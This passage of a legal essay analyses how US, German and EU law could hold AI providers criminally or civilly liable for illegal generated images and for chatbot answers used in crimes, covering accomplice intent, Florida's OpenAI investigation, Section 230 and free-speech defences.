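The European Union has dealt with these tools through administrative law. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed to add AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or CSAM to the AI Act's list of banned practices, and to give companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the breach does not lead to a criminal conviction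 or prison sentence under EU law.

The EU wording covers more general-purpose models than section 99 does. It applies to systems placed on the market either for the purpose of creating such images or without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. In case A, the maker of the photo editor could argue in an English court that a holiday-photo tool is not for use as a generator of nudes, and would probably win without discussing its filters. A European regulator could accept that the tool had an innocent purpose and still ask why a request for a "more glamorous" picture could produce a nude.

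## When the provider is an accomplice

A provider may have helped a user make an illegal image even if it neither made the image itself nor built a tool for that purpose. It trained the model, kept it running and delivered the result. Whether that help is criminal depends mostly on what someone at the provider thought about the user's crime. American prosecutors normally have to show that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. In Germany it is enough that the helper thought the crime possible and accepted it.

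### Purposeful help in American law

The Supreme Court explained the federal test in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which concerned a marijuana sale at which somebody fired a gun. An accomplice must take an affirmative step towards the offence with "the intent of facilitating the offense's commission". Someone who actively joins a crime, knowing what it involves, has that intent. The Court did not decide whether a gun-shop owner who sells to a known criminal, not caring how the gun will be used, is also an accomplice. A model provider is much more like the shop owner than like the people at the drug deal.

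California's courts had dealt with a similar business in *People v. Lauria* (1967), which Sheppard treats as the foundational case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but he gave them no special treatment. The appeals court held that knowingly serving them was not enough without an intent to further their crime. A jury might have inferred that intent if he had charged them higher prices. In a remark relevant to violent crime, the judges added that an answering service might be guilty on knowledge alone if it knew it was helping kidnappers collect a ransom and carried on.

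In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and found that the companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else. *Taamneh* was a civil case, but the Court built its test from the criminal law of complicity. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it applied the same ideas to gun makers that Mexico accused of supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. Knowing that some unidentified dealers broke the law did not make the gun makers accomplices, even if they could have done more to prevent it.

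Two federal prosecutions show when a provider's conduct amounts to purpose. Backpage was a classified ad website that the Justice Department called the leading forum for prostitution ads. FedEx carried parcels for online pharmacies that sold controlled drugs without valid prescriptions, and prosecutors alleged that it continued after warnings from two federal agencies and Congress. Just Security's guide identifies three differences between the cases that probably explain the outcomes.

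| | Backpage | FedEx | What might count against a model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the help | Staff rewrote illegal ads and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules | Carried parcels | Advising users on how to get past the safeguards |
| Who benefited | Mainly people selling illegal services | All customers alike | Features useful only to offenders |
| Business strategy | Pursued the market after its rival Craigslist closed its adult section | The pharmacies were a small part of the business | Marketing to groups known for illegal use |

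Neither case is a perfect precedent. The main Backpage charges fell under the Travel Act, which requires an intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity, a standard similar but not identical to complicity. Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty, and in November 2023 a jury convicted three more, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, who was found guilty only of money laundering. The FedEx case produced no ruling because prosecutors dropped the charges in June 2016, four days into the trial, without giving a reason. The judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx intended the illegal sales. FedEx's competitor UPS had already paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, so a company may pay heavily without being convicted.

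In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent generally "should not be held responsible for someone else's misuse of those tools". He was speaking about cryptocurrency software but added that the law is "technology neutral". Just Security concludes that federal charges against AI developers are unlikely without clear evidence of intent. But the speech does not bind later officials or state prosecutors such as Florida's.

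### Conditional intent and everyday business in German law

German law requires an accomplice to have intent regarding both his own help and the crime he is helping. Conditional intent is enough for both. In a 1996 case about false valuations of gemstones, the Federal Court of Justice held that a helper need not know when, where or against whom the principal will act, as long as he recognises the essential features of the crime. The FedEx managers would have faced a much greater risk of criminal liability under that test, because they could have described the illegal sales quite precisely.

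German courts limit accomplice liability for ordinary business, since otherwise every hardware shop would be at risk of prosecution. Supplying a customer counts as assistance if the supplier knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime. It normally does not if the supplier merely thinks criminal use is possible, unless the supplier sees such a high risk that he is in effect backing someone visibly inclined to offend. The Federal Court of Justice relied on this distinction in 2000, in a case about bank staff who helped customers move money abroad anonymously.

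This narrows the gap between the two countries. A German prosecutor still doesn't have to prove that a provider's managers wanted anyone to generate illegal images, but would have to show more than that they knew somebody might. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined how much more in a study at the University of Passau.

### What the Passau study found

Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario and listed eleven features of a model or service that could vary. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars then separately applied German law to the scenario and its variations. Their initial readings differed, but they resolved every difference through discussion.

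In the basic scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose image model that anyone can download. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards in training, and the terms of use do not mention CSAM. A user in Germany downloads the model and deliberately generates realistic illegal images. The developer cannot see, store or stop this. The user is the perpetrator, so the remaining question is whether the person legally responsible for the model intended to assist him, since negligence would not be enough.

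The quality of the moderation safeguards most affected whether the lawyers would infer intent. They think a charge of assistance is unlikely if the safeguards reduce the risk of illegal output to a level that criminal law still tolerates. Safeguards that are missing or behind the state of the art may indicate that the responsible person consciously accepted the risk. The study gives no figure for a tolerable risk.

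The inference is weaker than it looks, because falling short of professional standards is what lawyers ordinarily call negligence, and a two-person start-up may have poor filters out of ignorance. Weak safeguards are good evidence of acceptance when somebody knew that better ones existed and decided against them. The team similarly says that deciding not to act because of the expense could itself be evidence.

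The date on which a court judges the safeguards also matters. For a hosted model, the lawyers would judge them afresh at every request, because the operator can update the system at any time. For a model that users download, they would judge them at the time of download rather than publication. On this view, if a developer publishes a model with the best available safeguards in 2025 and a user downloads it in 2027, when much better ones exist, the developer could fall below the standard without having done anything further.

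That result is hard to reconcile with the rule that intent must accompany the act. The developer's last act was publishing the file, when the safeguards were good. A prosecutor would have to treat leaving the file online as a continuing act, or show that the developer had a duty to update or remove it. The problem is worst for researchers who deposit models in permanent archives, where they may be unable to change anything. The team therefore recommends hosted models over downloadable ones.

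**Terms of use.** A clause forbidding users to generate CSAM does not protect the provider. The lawyers think it can even help the prosecution, as evidence that the provider "foresaw—and accepted!" the risk. The clause is convincing evidence of foresight, since nobody bans something they have never thought of, but it does not by itself show acceptance, because people usually forbid things they do not want. A ban that nobody enforces is more suspicious. The same issue arises under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess serious risks. An assessment that mentions CSAM proves foresight, but whether the developer accepted the risk depends on what it did about it.

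The lawyers also considered what happens when another company modifies a model and publishes its own version. The risk of liability then shifts mainly to that company, because it is closer to the user. The original developer is harder to convict but could still be convicted. A developer who modifies its own model stays responsible for both versions.

Whether a model was meant for general use or for pictures of people made no difference to the analysis. Advertising a model for nudity can help to prove the provider's intent, and making one specifically for CSAM shows it clearly. Running a service can also make the provider a principal. If the person responsible knows that users' stored images include CSAM and sells the data anyway, he could be guilty of distributing it himself.

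Moving abroad does not help either, according to the four lawyers. German prosecutors can pursue certain offences, including CSAM offences, anywhere in the world, even if nobody involved is German. They might therefore be able to prosecute an American manager over illegal images, even though they could not do so over a chatbot's Holocaust denial. After the Grok scandal, Steffen Herbold, the computer scientist who led the research, applied its main test to a real service. He doubted that limiting image generation to paying users was enough when the safeguards were so easy to get around, according to the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*.

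No court has ruled on these questions. The team knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI, and acknowledges that other experts might read the law differently. Agreement among four lawyers after discussion is better evidence than one lawyer's opinion, but two of the four are prosecutors, and none had to justify their reading to a defence lawyer.

Germany has tried something similar before. In May 1998 a Munich court gave Felix Somm, who headed the German subsidiary of the internet provider CompuServe, a two-year suspended sentence because customers could reach illegal images through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction in November 1999. The team writes that providers lacked legal certainty until new legislation in 2007.

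### Knowing that some outputs will be illegal

An operator can be almost sure that some outputs will be illegal without knowing which. Legal scholars call this statistical knowledge, and it is probably the hardest idea in this area. Suppose a hosted service generates 100 million pictures a day, and one in a million is illegal. Its managers can expect about 100 illegal pictures a day but don't know which ones they will be.

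Practical certainty is enough for knowledge, and a person need not know who the victim will be. A man who puts a bomb on a full airliner knowingly kills the passengers, even if he could not name any of them. The managers are practically certain that running the service tomorrow will produce illegal pictures, so if they run it anyway, they arguably do so knowing the result.

The bomber, however, performs one act that is practically certain to kill. The service answers each request separately, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being illegal. An illegal answer is practically certain only across a whole day's requests, so the argument depends on treating the day's operation as one act.

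Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of criminal law and torts, discusses statistical knowledge in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A company that undertakes a huge construction project may be almost sure that some worker will die, yet the law does not normally treat it as having killed him knowingly. Simons thinks this is broadly right, and that statistical knowledge is usually less blameworthy than knowledge about a particular victim. If adding up small risks were always enough to prove knowledge, a railway would come closer to killing knowingly with each train it added, even if each journey became safer.

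A test of practical certainty can't distinguish between providers with very different rates of illegal output. For example, a provider that produces an illegal picture once in a billion outputs should expect ten after ten billion outputs. A provider that produces one in every hundred outputs should expect ten after a thousand. Both are about equally certain to have produced at least one, but each of the second provider's outputs is ten million times more likely to be illegal. A recklessness test can distinguish them because it covers only unjustified risks and a court can consider the benefits and precautions.

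In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people and companies that design and use AI to objective standards, such as taking reasonable care to reduce risk, instead of looking for intentions in the AI itself. A court would then ask whether the managers did enough to reduce the number of illegal pictures from 100, and it would not matter whether they "knew" about them. This suits civil law, which Ayres and Balkin mostly discuss, but it doesn't solve the problem for complicity, because carelessness alone doesn't make anyone an accomplice.

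Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley are less confident that one rule can cover all systems. Their *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) compares the kinds of harmful output that safety testers look for with several areas of American law, including the law on speech that forms part of a crime. They find many obstacles to holding companies liable but reject blanket immunity, and stress that liability depends on technical design.

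Design matters partly because better filters gradually turn statistical knowledge into knowledge of particular cases. Suppose the service's filter catches 90 per cent of illegal pictures and wrongly flags one lawful picture in 10,000. It will flag about 10,090 pictures a day, only 90 of them illegal. A manager who looks at the list still knows almost nothing about any one picture. If the false alarm rate drops to one in ten million, the filter flags about 100 pictures a day, 90 of them illegal. Anyone who decides to deliver those pictures believes that each one is probably illegal.

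The debate rarely decides the outcome for American accomplices, because the law requires purpose and even full knowledge falls short of that. It matters more for offences that require only knowledge, such as distribution. In Germany the foreseeable crime has to be specific enough for the helper to recognise its essential features. The managers of an image service know fairly exactly what offence to expect, which is that some user will obtain an illegal image of a child, while the managers of a general chatbot can foresee only that some user may one day hurt somebody in some way.

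English law has an offence that comes close to covering statistical knowledge. Section 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it a crime to do something capable of assisting one or more of several offences, believing that at least one of them will be committed but without any belief as to which. Parliament was thinking of, for example, a driver who takes a gang to a house without knowing whether they plan a burglary or a murder. The section deals with uncertainty about the type of offence, so a court might refuse to extend it to uncertainty about which of a million customers will offend. A provider could also rely on the Act's defence of having acted reasonably.

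### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, is charged with murder and attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the court filings include more than 200 AI messages, and his trial was set for 19 October 2026.

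Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that in the hours and minutes before the attack Ikner asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. He had also asked about his gun and ammunition. Uthmeier later extended the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the main suspect had also used ChatGPT.

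The legal basis is section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes. The Florida Senate's *Principal in first degree* (2024) defines a principal in the first degree as anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence, provided that somebody commits or attempts it. Florida therefore calls accomplices principals too. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

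"Counsels" is a natural word for what a chatbot does, but an accomplice must also have a particular mental state. The state's standard jury instruction, quoted in *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida*, requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", as well as words or acts that were intended to help and did help. A person who gave the same answers would be guilty only if he wanted the shooting to happen. A campus receptionist who tells a stranger when the student union is busy is not a murderer, and probably would not be even if she had a bad feeling about the stranger.

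OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). OpenAI also said it had shared information with the police on its own initiative. In June, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported a further statement that the models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in both cases to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals.

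A provider can be an accomplice even if the information it gave was public, because help does not have to be indispensable. A man who looks up a bus timetable for a robber's escape has assisted the robbery if he intends to help. The fact that the information was public is more useful as evidence about intent, because it suggests that ChatGPT told Ikner what it would have told anybody. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows how important intent can be. The relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had used. A federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed, largely because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its defence, that it intended criminals to use the book.

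Prosecutors would have to find a comparable intent inside OpenAI. They have subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten harm, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and of employees who work on ChatGPT. These records could show who knew what. Some federal courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew, but combined knowledge does not establish a purpose. Prosecutors would also find it hard to charge the company for failing to alert the police, which Uthmeier has also criticised, unless a law required it to do so.

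A charge of reckless or negligent killing would not require proof of purpose. Florida's manslaughter law covers "culpable negligence", and a company charged under it would be a principal in its own right. The precedents Just Security collects are discouraging for prosecutors. In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fire in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank Ford allegedly knew was dangerous. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The California case *People v. Knoller* (2007) went further and allowed a murder charge against a woman whose dogs killed a neighbour, but she had received repeated warnings about those two dogs, and there had been about 30 earlier incidents.

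Prosecutors would also have to show that OpenAI caused the deaths even though the gunman freely chose to kill. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted both parents of a school shooter of involuntary manslaughter despite this difficulty. Those parents had given their son access to the gun, and the school had shown them a disturbing drawing of his on the morning of the attack. Nobody has alleged that an OpenAI employee was similarly aware of Ikner before the shooting.

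On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a different law, with criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems participate in a crime. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that liability could reach any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including one with practical control over its design, training or safety settings. The penalties could include fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that they could also include suspension of the company's business in the state.

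His office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, which is the most important omission in the proposal. If the eventual bill required purpose, it would add little to section 777.011 except new penalties. If it required neither knowledge nor intent, a company with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none, and a company that only distributed someone else's open-weight model might be guilty too. The legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027. A new offence could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

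Florida's civil case has moved faster than its criminal investigation. On 1 June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly under consumer-protection law, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state asked for an order halting the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). None of these steps requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted a crime to happen. The criminal investigation was still open in September, and no charges against OpenAI or its staff had become public by early December 2026.

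### The campus questions under both standards

Case C, in which a chatbot accurately answers factual questions from a future gunman, is a simplified version of the Florida allegations. The table does not account for federal platform immunity, which may affect a state prosecution in the United States.

| What people at the provider knew or did | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the conversation | Not accomplices | Not accomplices |
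| A filter flagged it, but nobody opened the file | Not accomplices | Probably not, unless staff took such flags to be reliable and ignored them |
| A reviewer read it, believed the threat and let the chatbot go on answering | Probably not an accomplice | Possibly an accomplice, and probably guilty of failing to report a planned murder |
| Staff adapted the service to help people plan attacks | Accomplices | Accomplices |

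In the top row, the provider would not be an accomplice under either standard, but for different reasons. An American court would find no purpose. A German court could accept that the managers foresaw violent users in general, but that is too vague to count as intent to assist this shooting. Answering ordinary factual questions is also everyday business. The result would probably be the same even if the chatbot's safeguards were below the state of the art. The Passau lawyers treat weak safeguards as a sign that a provider accepted that its model would produce illegal images. Here the chatbot's answers were lawful, and no filter could have blocked them all without also refusing hunters and novelists.

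The American and German standards diverge once a person understands what a particular user is planning. An American reviewer who callously does nothing still lacks the purpose that *Rosemond* requires, because she does not want anybody to die. A prosecutor could argue from the remark in *Lauria* about ransom calls, though, and the gun-shop question remains open. In Germany, a reviewer who had the power to close the account, expected an attack and resigned herself to it could have conditional intent. Section 138 of the German Criminal Code is simpler to apply. It punishes anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented and fails to tell the authorities or the intended victim.

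Both versions depend on somebody reading the conversation in time. A question about weapons three weeks before a shooting looks like thousands of others, and the questions that reveal the user's intent may come only minutes before it.

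## Whether platform immunity covers generated content

A provider whose conduct fits an offence may still escape conviction, because many countries shield internet services from liability for what their customers post. This immunity is meant for services that carry other people's content, which would otherwise have to check every post in advance. Most criminal offences do not require a court to decide who the author is, but immunity does. The operator may be immune if a generated image is the user's content, but not if the operator is even partly its author.

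### Section 230, clause by clause

The broadest immunity comes from Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996. A year earlier, a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. That rule penalised services for moderating, and Congress reversed it by providing that no "interactive computer service" shall "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, trace how courts have read each of these phrases.

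Courts read "interactive computer service" broadly, and a hosted chatbot would easily qualify. But the definition requires a service that gives multiple users access to a server. A developer that only publishes weights for people to run on their own computers would have trouble meeting it.

For the immunity to apply, the charge or claim must also treat the service as a publisher or speaker. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a hoaxer had put a man's phone number on advertisements for offensive T-shirts, and the man complained that AOL was slow to remove them. The appeals court held that AOL was immune because deciding whether to withdraw content is part of a publisher's job. A service can therefore keep its American immunity even if it knows about an illegal post. The immunity does not cover claims that have nothing to do with publishing. Courts let people sue the maker of Snapchat over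 a filter that allegedly encouraged reckless driving, and another site for failing to warn users about rapists who found victims through it. A prosecutor who blamed an operator for not alerting the police could make a similar argument.

The last phrase matters most for generated content. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Most courts use the "material contribution" test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) to decide whether a service shares that responsibility. A service does if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com made people looking for a flatmate answer set questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, and displayed the answers in their profiles. Housing agencies sued over the discriminatory preferences. The Ninth Circuit, the federal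 appeals court for the western states, refused immunity for the set questions and answers but granted it for whatever users wrote in an open comments box.

Another appeals court applied the test in 2009 to a website that sold private phone records. It held that a service is responsible if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". An image generator with a "Spicy" mode, such as Grok's, looks more like the set questions in the earlier case than the comments box.

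Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, and it specifically lists the chapters on obscenity and child exploitation among the laws it leaves unaffected. Steven Anderegg was charged under the obscenity chapter, so a federal prosecutor who brought similar charges against an image service would not have to argue about Section 230 immunity.

Section 230 would constrain state prosecutors, because states may enforce only laws that are consistent with it. In 2017 a California judge dismissed state pimping charges against Backpage's executives, reasoning that the charges would hold a publisher liable for its advertisers' words. The judge let money-laundering charges go ahead (*Backpage Executives Must Face Money Laundering Charges Despite Section 230*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2017). In 2018 Congress made an exception for some state sex-trafficking and prostitution cases, but not for state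 crimes in general. Florida's attorney general, who is investigating OpenAI over a campus shooting, could therefore face a defence that a federal prosecutor would not.

Two 2025 rulings on election deepfakes show how much the wording of a state law matters. In August, Judge John Mendez struck down a California law that required platforms to remove such videos when users reported them (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). He found that it conflicted with Section 230 (Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*). In Minnesota, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides a law that makes it a crime to share election deepfakes knowingly and with intent to harm a candidate or influence the vote (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota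 Deep Fake Law*). Both laws concern videos that people post, and a state law about what an operator's own model writes would also raise the question of whose content that is.

### Is the output the user's content?

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) collects the arguments on both sides. The argument for immunity has four premises:

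1. A model produces nothing until a user enters a prompt.
2. Whatever the output contains beyond the prompt comes from text and pictures that other people published and the developer used for training.
3. The model combines the two by a statistical procedure that is the same for lawful and unlawful requests.
4. A service that processes other people's information by such a neutral procedure does not create or develop it.

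One argument for immunity is that the output is information from others. Jess Miers, a law professor, made a version of this argument in March 2023, describing ChatGPT as "entirely driven by third-party input".

The first premise is true but proves little, since a ghostwriter also waits for a commission. The second is the weakest, because models produce claims that appear nowhere in their training data, such as ChatGPT's false accusation against the radio host Mark Walters. Likewise, a nude picture of an acquaintance doesn't exist until the image editor generates it. The third describes sampling fairly well but leaves out the system prompt and any special modes, which the operator chooses.

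The fourth premise rests on precedent. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, Google's results page had run extracts together so that a man seemed to have been involved in a case about indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held Google immune, even though its software had trimmed and rearranged the text. Two trial courts have protected search engines' automatic suggestions. But the services in those cases showed words that other people had written or searched for, whereas a model composes new text.

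The opposing argument only has to show that the operator's system contributed materially to the illegal feature. The definition covers anyone responsible "in part", so the operator would then lose immunity even if the user contributed more. This is compatible with the usual view in criminal law that the user makes the image, because one image can have several makers.

Immunity still depends on how much of the unlawful content the system contributed. If a user pastes in a defamatory letter and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, the user supplied all of the defamation, and the operator has a good claim to immunity. If he asks what a stranger has been convicted of and the chatbot invents a crime, the defamation comes entirely from the system. A case in which a user explicitly asks for a nude of a real woman lies in between, because the user supplies the idea and her photo, and the operator's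 system generates the body. Since the offence concerns the picture rather than the idea, the better view is that the operator contributed materially, though the contrary view is reasonable.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, whose work the Congressional Research Service quotes, place AI products on a spectrum from search engine to creative engine, with Section 230 immunity more likely at the search end. An operator is therefore most likely to be immune when its model repeats a web page word for word, but that is also when it is most exposed to copyright claims, which Section 230 does not block.

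Section 230 protects users as well as services. Someone who reposts a chatbot's defamatory answer could argue that the answer came from another content provider, the chatbot's operator, so a ruling that operators are authors would help people who repost its output. The argument is weaker for someone whose own prompt led the chatbot to produce the defamation.

### What judges and legislators have said

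During a Supreme Court argument in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect AI-written poetry and polemics, because writing them goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it protects a service only if the service did not contribute to the content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Neither Gorsuch's remark nor Cox's opinion is binding on courts.

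A trial court gave a fuller answer in *Bouck v. Meta* on 24 March 2026. People who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had entered a rough message and that Meta's AI tool had written text and made images around it. Judge Richard Seeborg refused Meta immunity at this early stage. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

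On the same day he dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because the plaintiffs there complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the scammers' advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, interprets *Bouck* to mean that the immunity does not cover anything new that a model writes. Together, the two cases clearly separate writing content from distributing it. But the *Bouck* ruling assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and does not bind other courts, and Seeborg dismissed the case in June because federal securities law barred the claims.

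Seeborg also made a remark about knowledge that prosecutors may find useful. Meta said that only software had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not now claim that it "had no idea what was going on". Goldman, a law professor, objects that the judge did not seriously consider when a machine's detection amounts to knowledge or when relying on machines amounts to wilful blindness. The ruling settles neither question. Applying the remark in a criminal trial would be a large step, because the prosecution has to prove what a person knew.

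AI companies have been reluctant to claim Section 230 immunity. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not claimed it in the best-known suit against the company. OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly unwilling to apply the immunity to generative AI at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

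The lawsuits over Grok's sexual images may produce a clearer ruling. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California in March 2026, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, called their suit a possible test of Section 230. In September a federal judge refused to pause or transfer a separate proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). xAI has also sued one of its users over illegal Grok images (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026).

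An appeals court may take years to rule on whether Section 230 covers generated content. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeals in a case brought by California and other plaintiffs, holding that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 protection (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*), so it normally has to defend the whole case first. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises this because much of the immunity's purpose is to spare platforms the cost of a long lawsuit.

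In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity for civil claims and criminal charges, including state ones, over a service's use or provision of generative AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. It was so broad that a platform might have lost its immunity for a user's post by translating the post with a generative model.

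Miers now expects that AI companies will eventually need a new immunity designed for them. She told Reason that it is hard to justify liability where a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Section 230 currently doesn't take safeguards into account, so an operator with excellent filters is as responsible for the text its model composes as an operator with none.

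### Whether the output is protected speech

Unlike Section 230, which covers only other people's content, the First Amendment also protects authors and limits what a legislature may forbid. It protects Holocaust denial by a person, but whether it protects the same words from a chatbot is unsettled.

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself in February 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she also did not decide the defences that depended on treating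 the defendants as publishers. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Users' right to receive information is probably the best argument for protection, because it applies even if nobody at the company meant anything by the output. A second argument is that developers express themselves through the way they train and instruct a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be its own expression. But in a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice when the owners leave the decision to an AI tool.

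The same problem has arisen in Minnesota, which since 1 August 2026 has banned companies from offering tools that make realistic fake nudes of identifiable people. The law is civil, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. xAI challenged the law as a violation of free speech. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) describes one of xAI's examples, a picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers.

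Minnesota replied that xAI was not speaking. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the company's description of Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". It also quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) for the idea that tools for other people's content are not content themselves. *Dyroff* is a Section 230 case that the platform won, so the state's best argument against xAI's free-speech claim is close to the argument xAI would need to claim immunity.

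On 4 September 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification ban, and xAI's suit against it continues (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, but he did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

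A company may not be able to claim both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity for the same output. A federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they cannot also be somebody else's content under Section 230. On that reasoning, an operator that calls its chatbot's answers its own speech gives up the immunity. Other courts, including Judge Seeborg's in *Suddeth*, still treat recommendations as ordinary publishing. An operator could avoid the conflict by relying only on its users' First Amendment right to receive the answers.

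### The European hosting exemption

Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a hosting service is not liable for storing information "provided by a recipient of the service", which normally means a user. It loses the exemption if it has actual knowledge of the illegal content and does not act quickly to remove it. The exemption applies to any kind of liability, including under national criminal law, so a German or French court has to apply it in a prosecution. In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 would not affect a federal prosecution.

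The exemption could matter a great deal in Germany, because actual knowledge is a stricter requirement than conditional intent. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that actual knowledge means knowing of specific illegal content, and that a general awareness that users post some is not enough. Where the exemption applies, it protects a manager who merely expected illegal content. For example, xAI says it made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in 2026. It plainly knows about the images it reported, but those reports don't give it actual knowledge of the next one.

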